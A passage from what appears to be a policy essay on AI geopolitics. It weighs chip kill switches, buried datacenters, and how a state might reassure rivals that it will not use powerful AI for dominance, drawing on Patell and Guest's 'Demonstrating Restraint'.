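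A state could also manufacture chips without the switch, as China might be able to do through Huawei. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react. But if the state had already buried its datacenters, its rivals would have fewer ways to respond. Rivals that wanted both a switch and bunkers would therefore be wise to test the switch thoroughly before building the bunkers.

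### What a state can do without an agreement

A government could announce its protective measures in advance, explain which enemies they are meant to stop, and invite foreign experts to visit. These steps would cost little and might prevent some misunderstandings, but they would prove little about the site's future use, because the owner could change it after the visitors leave.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Besides the commitment problem, they point out that leaders and their aims change, so a rival may believe the current government and still fear the next one. Both problems also apply to promises to limit protection. Public promises might do little to reassure rivals, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an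 adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

Keeping the most sensitive work at open sites is more convincing than a promise, because moving a gigawatt of computing underground would take years and be hard to hide, whereas a president can abandon a promise in a day. A government could, for example, put its records and hospital systems in small bunkers while companies trained frontier models in ordinary buildings. The UAE's reported plans would come close to this. The reassurance would be weaker if the government could quickly surround those buildings with interceptors, or if it had a large hidden site elsewhere.

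The MAIM defender commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could also limit its rival's protection by threatening to sabotage any large underground datacenter the rival tried to build. This needs no treaty, but it could lead to the attack that an agreement on bunkers is meant to prevent.

Patell and Guest note that a rival may already doubt that AI can bring dominance, or that the United States would use it that way, so even a little reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. In the earlier example of a closing window, the government attacks because it sees a 30% chance that the project will bring its rival dominance. If reassurance lowered that estimate below 25%, the government would do better to wait, even with the bunker under construction.
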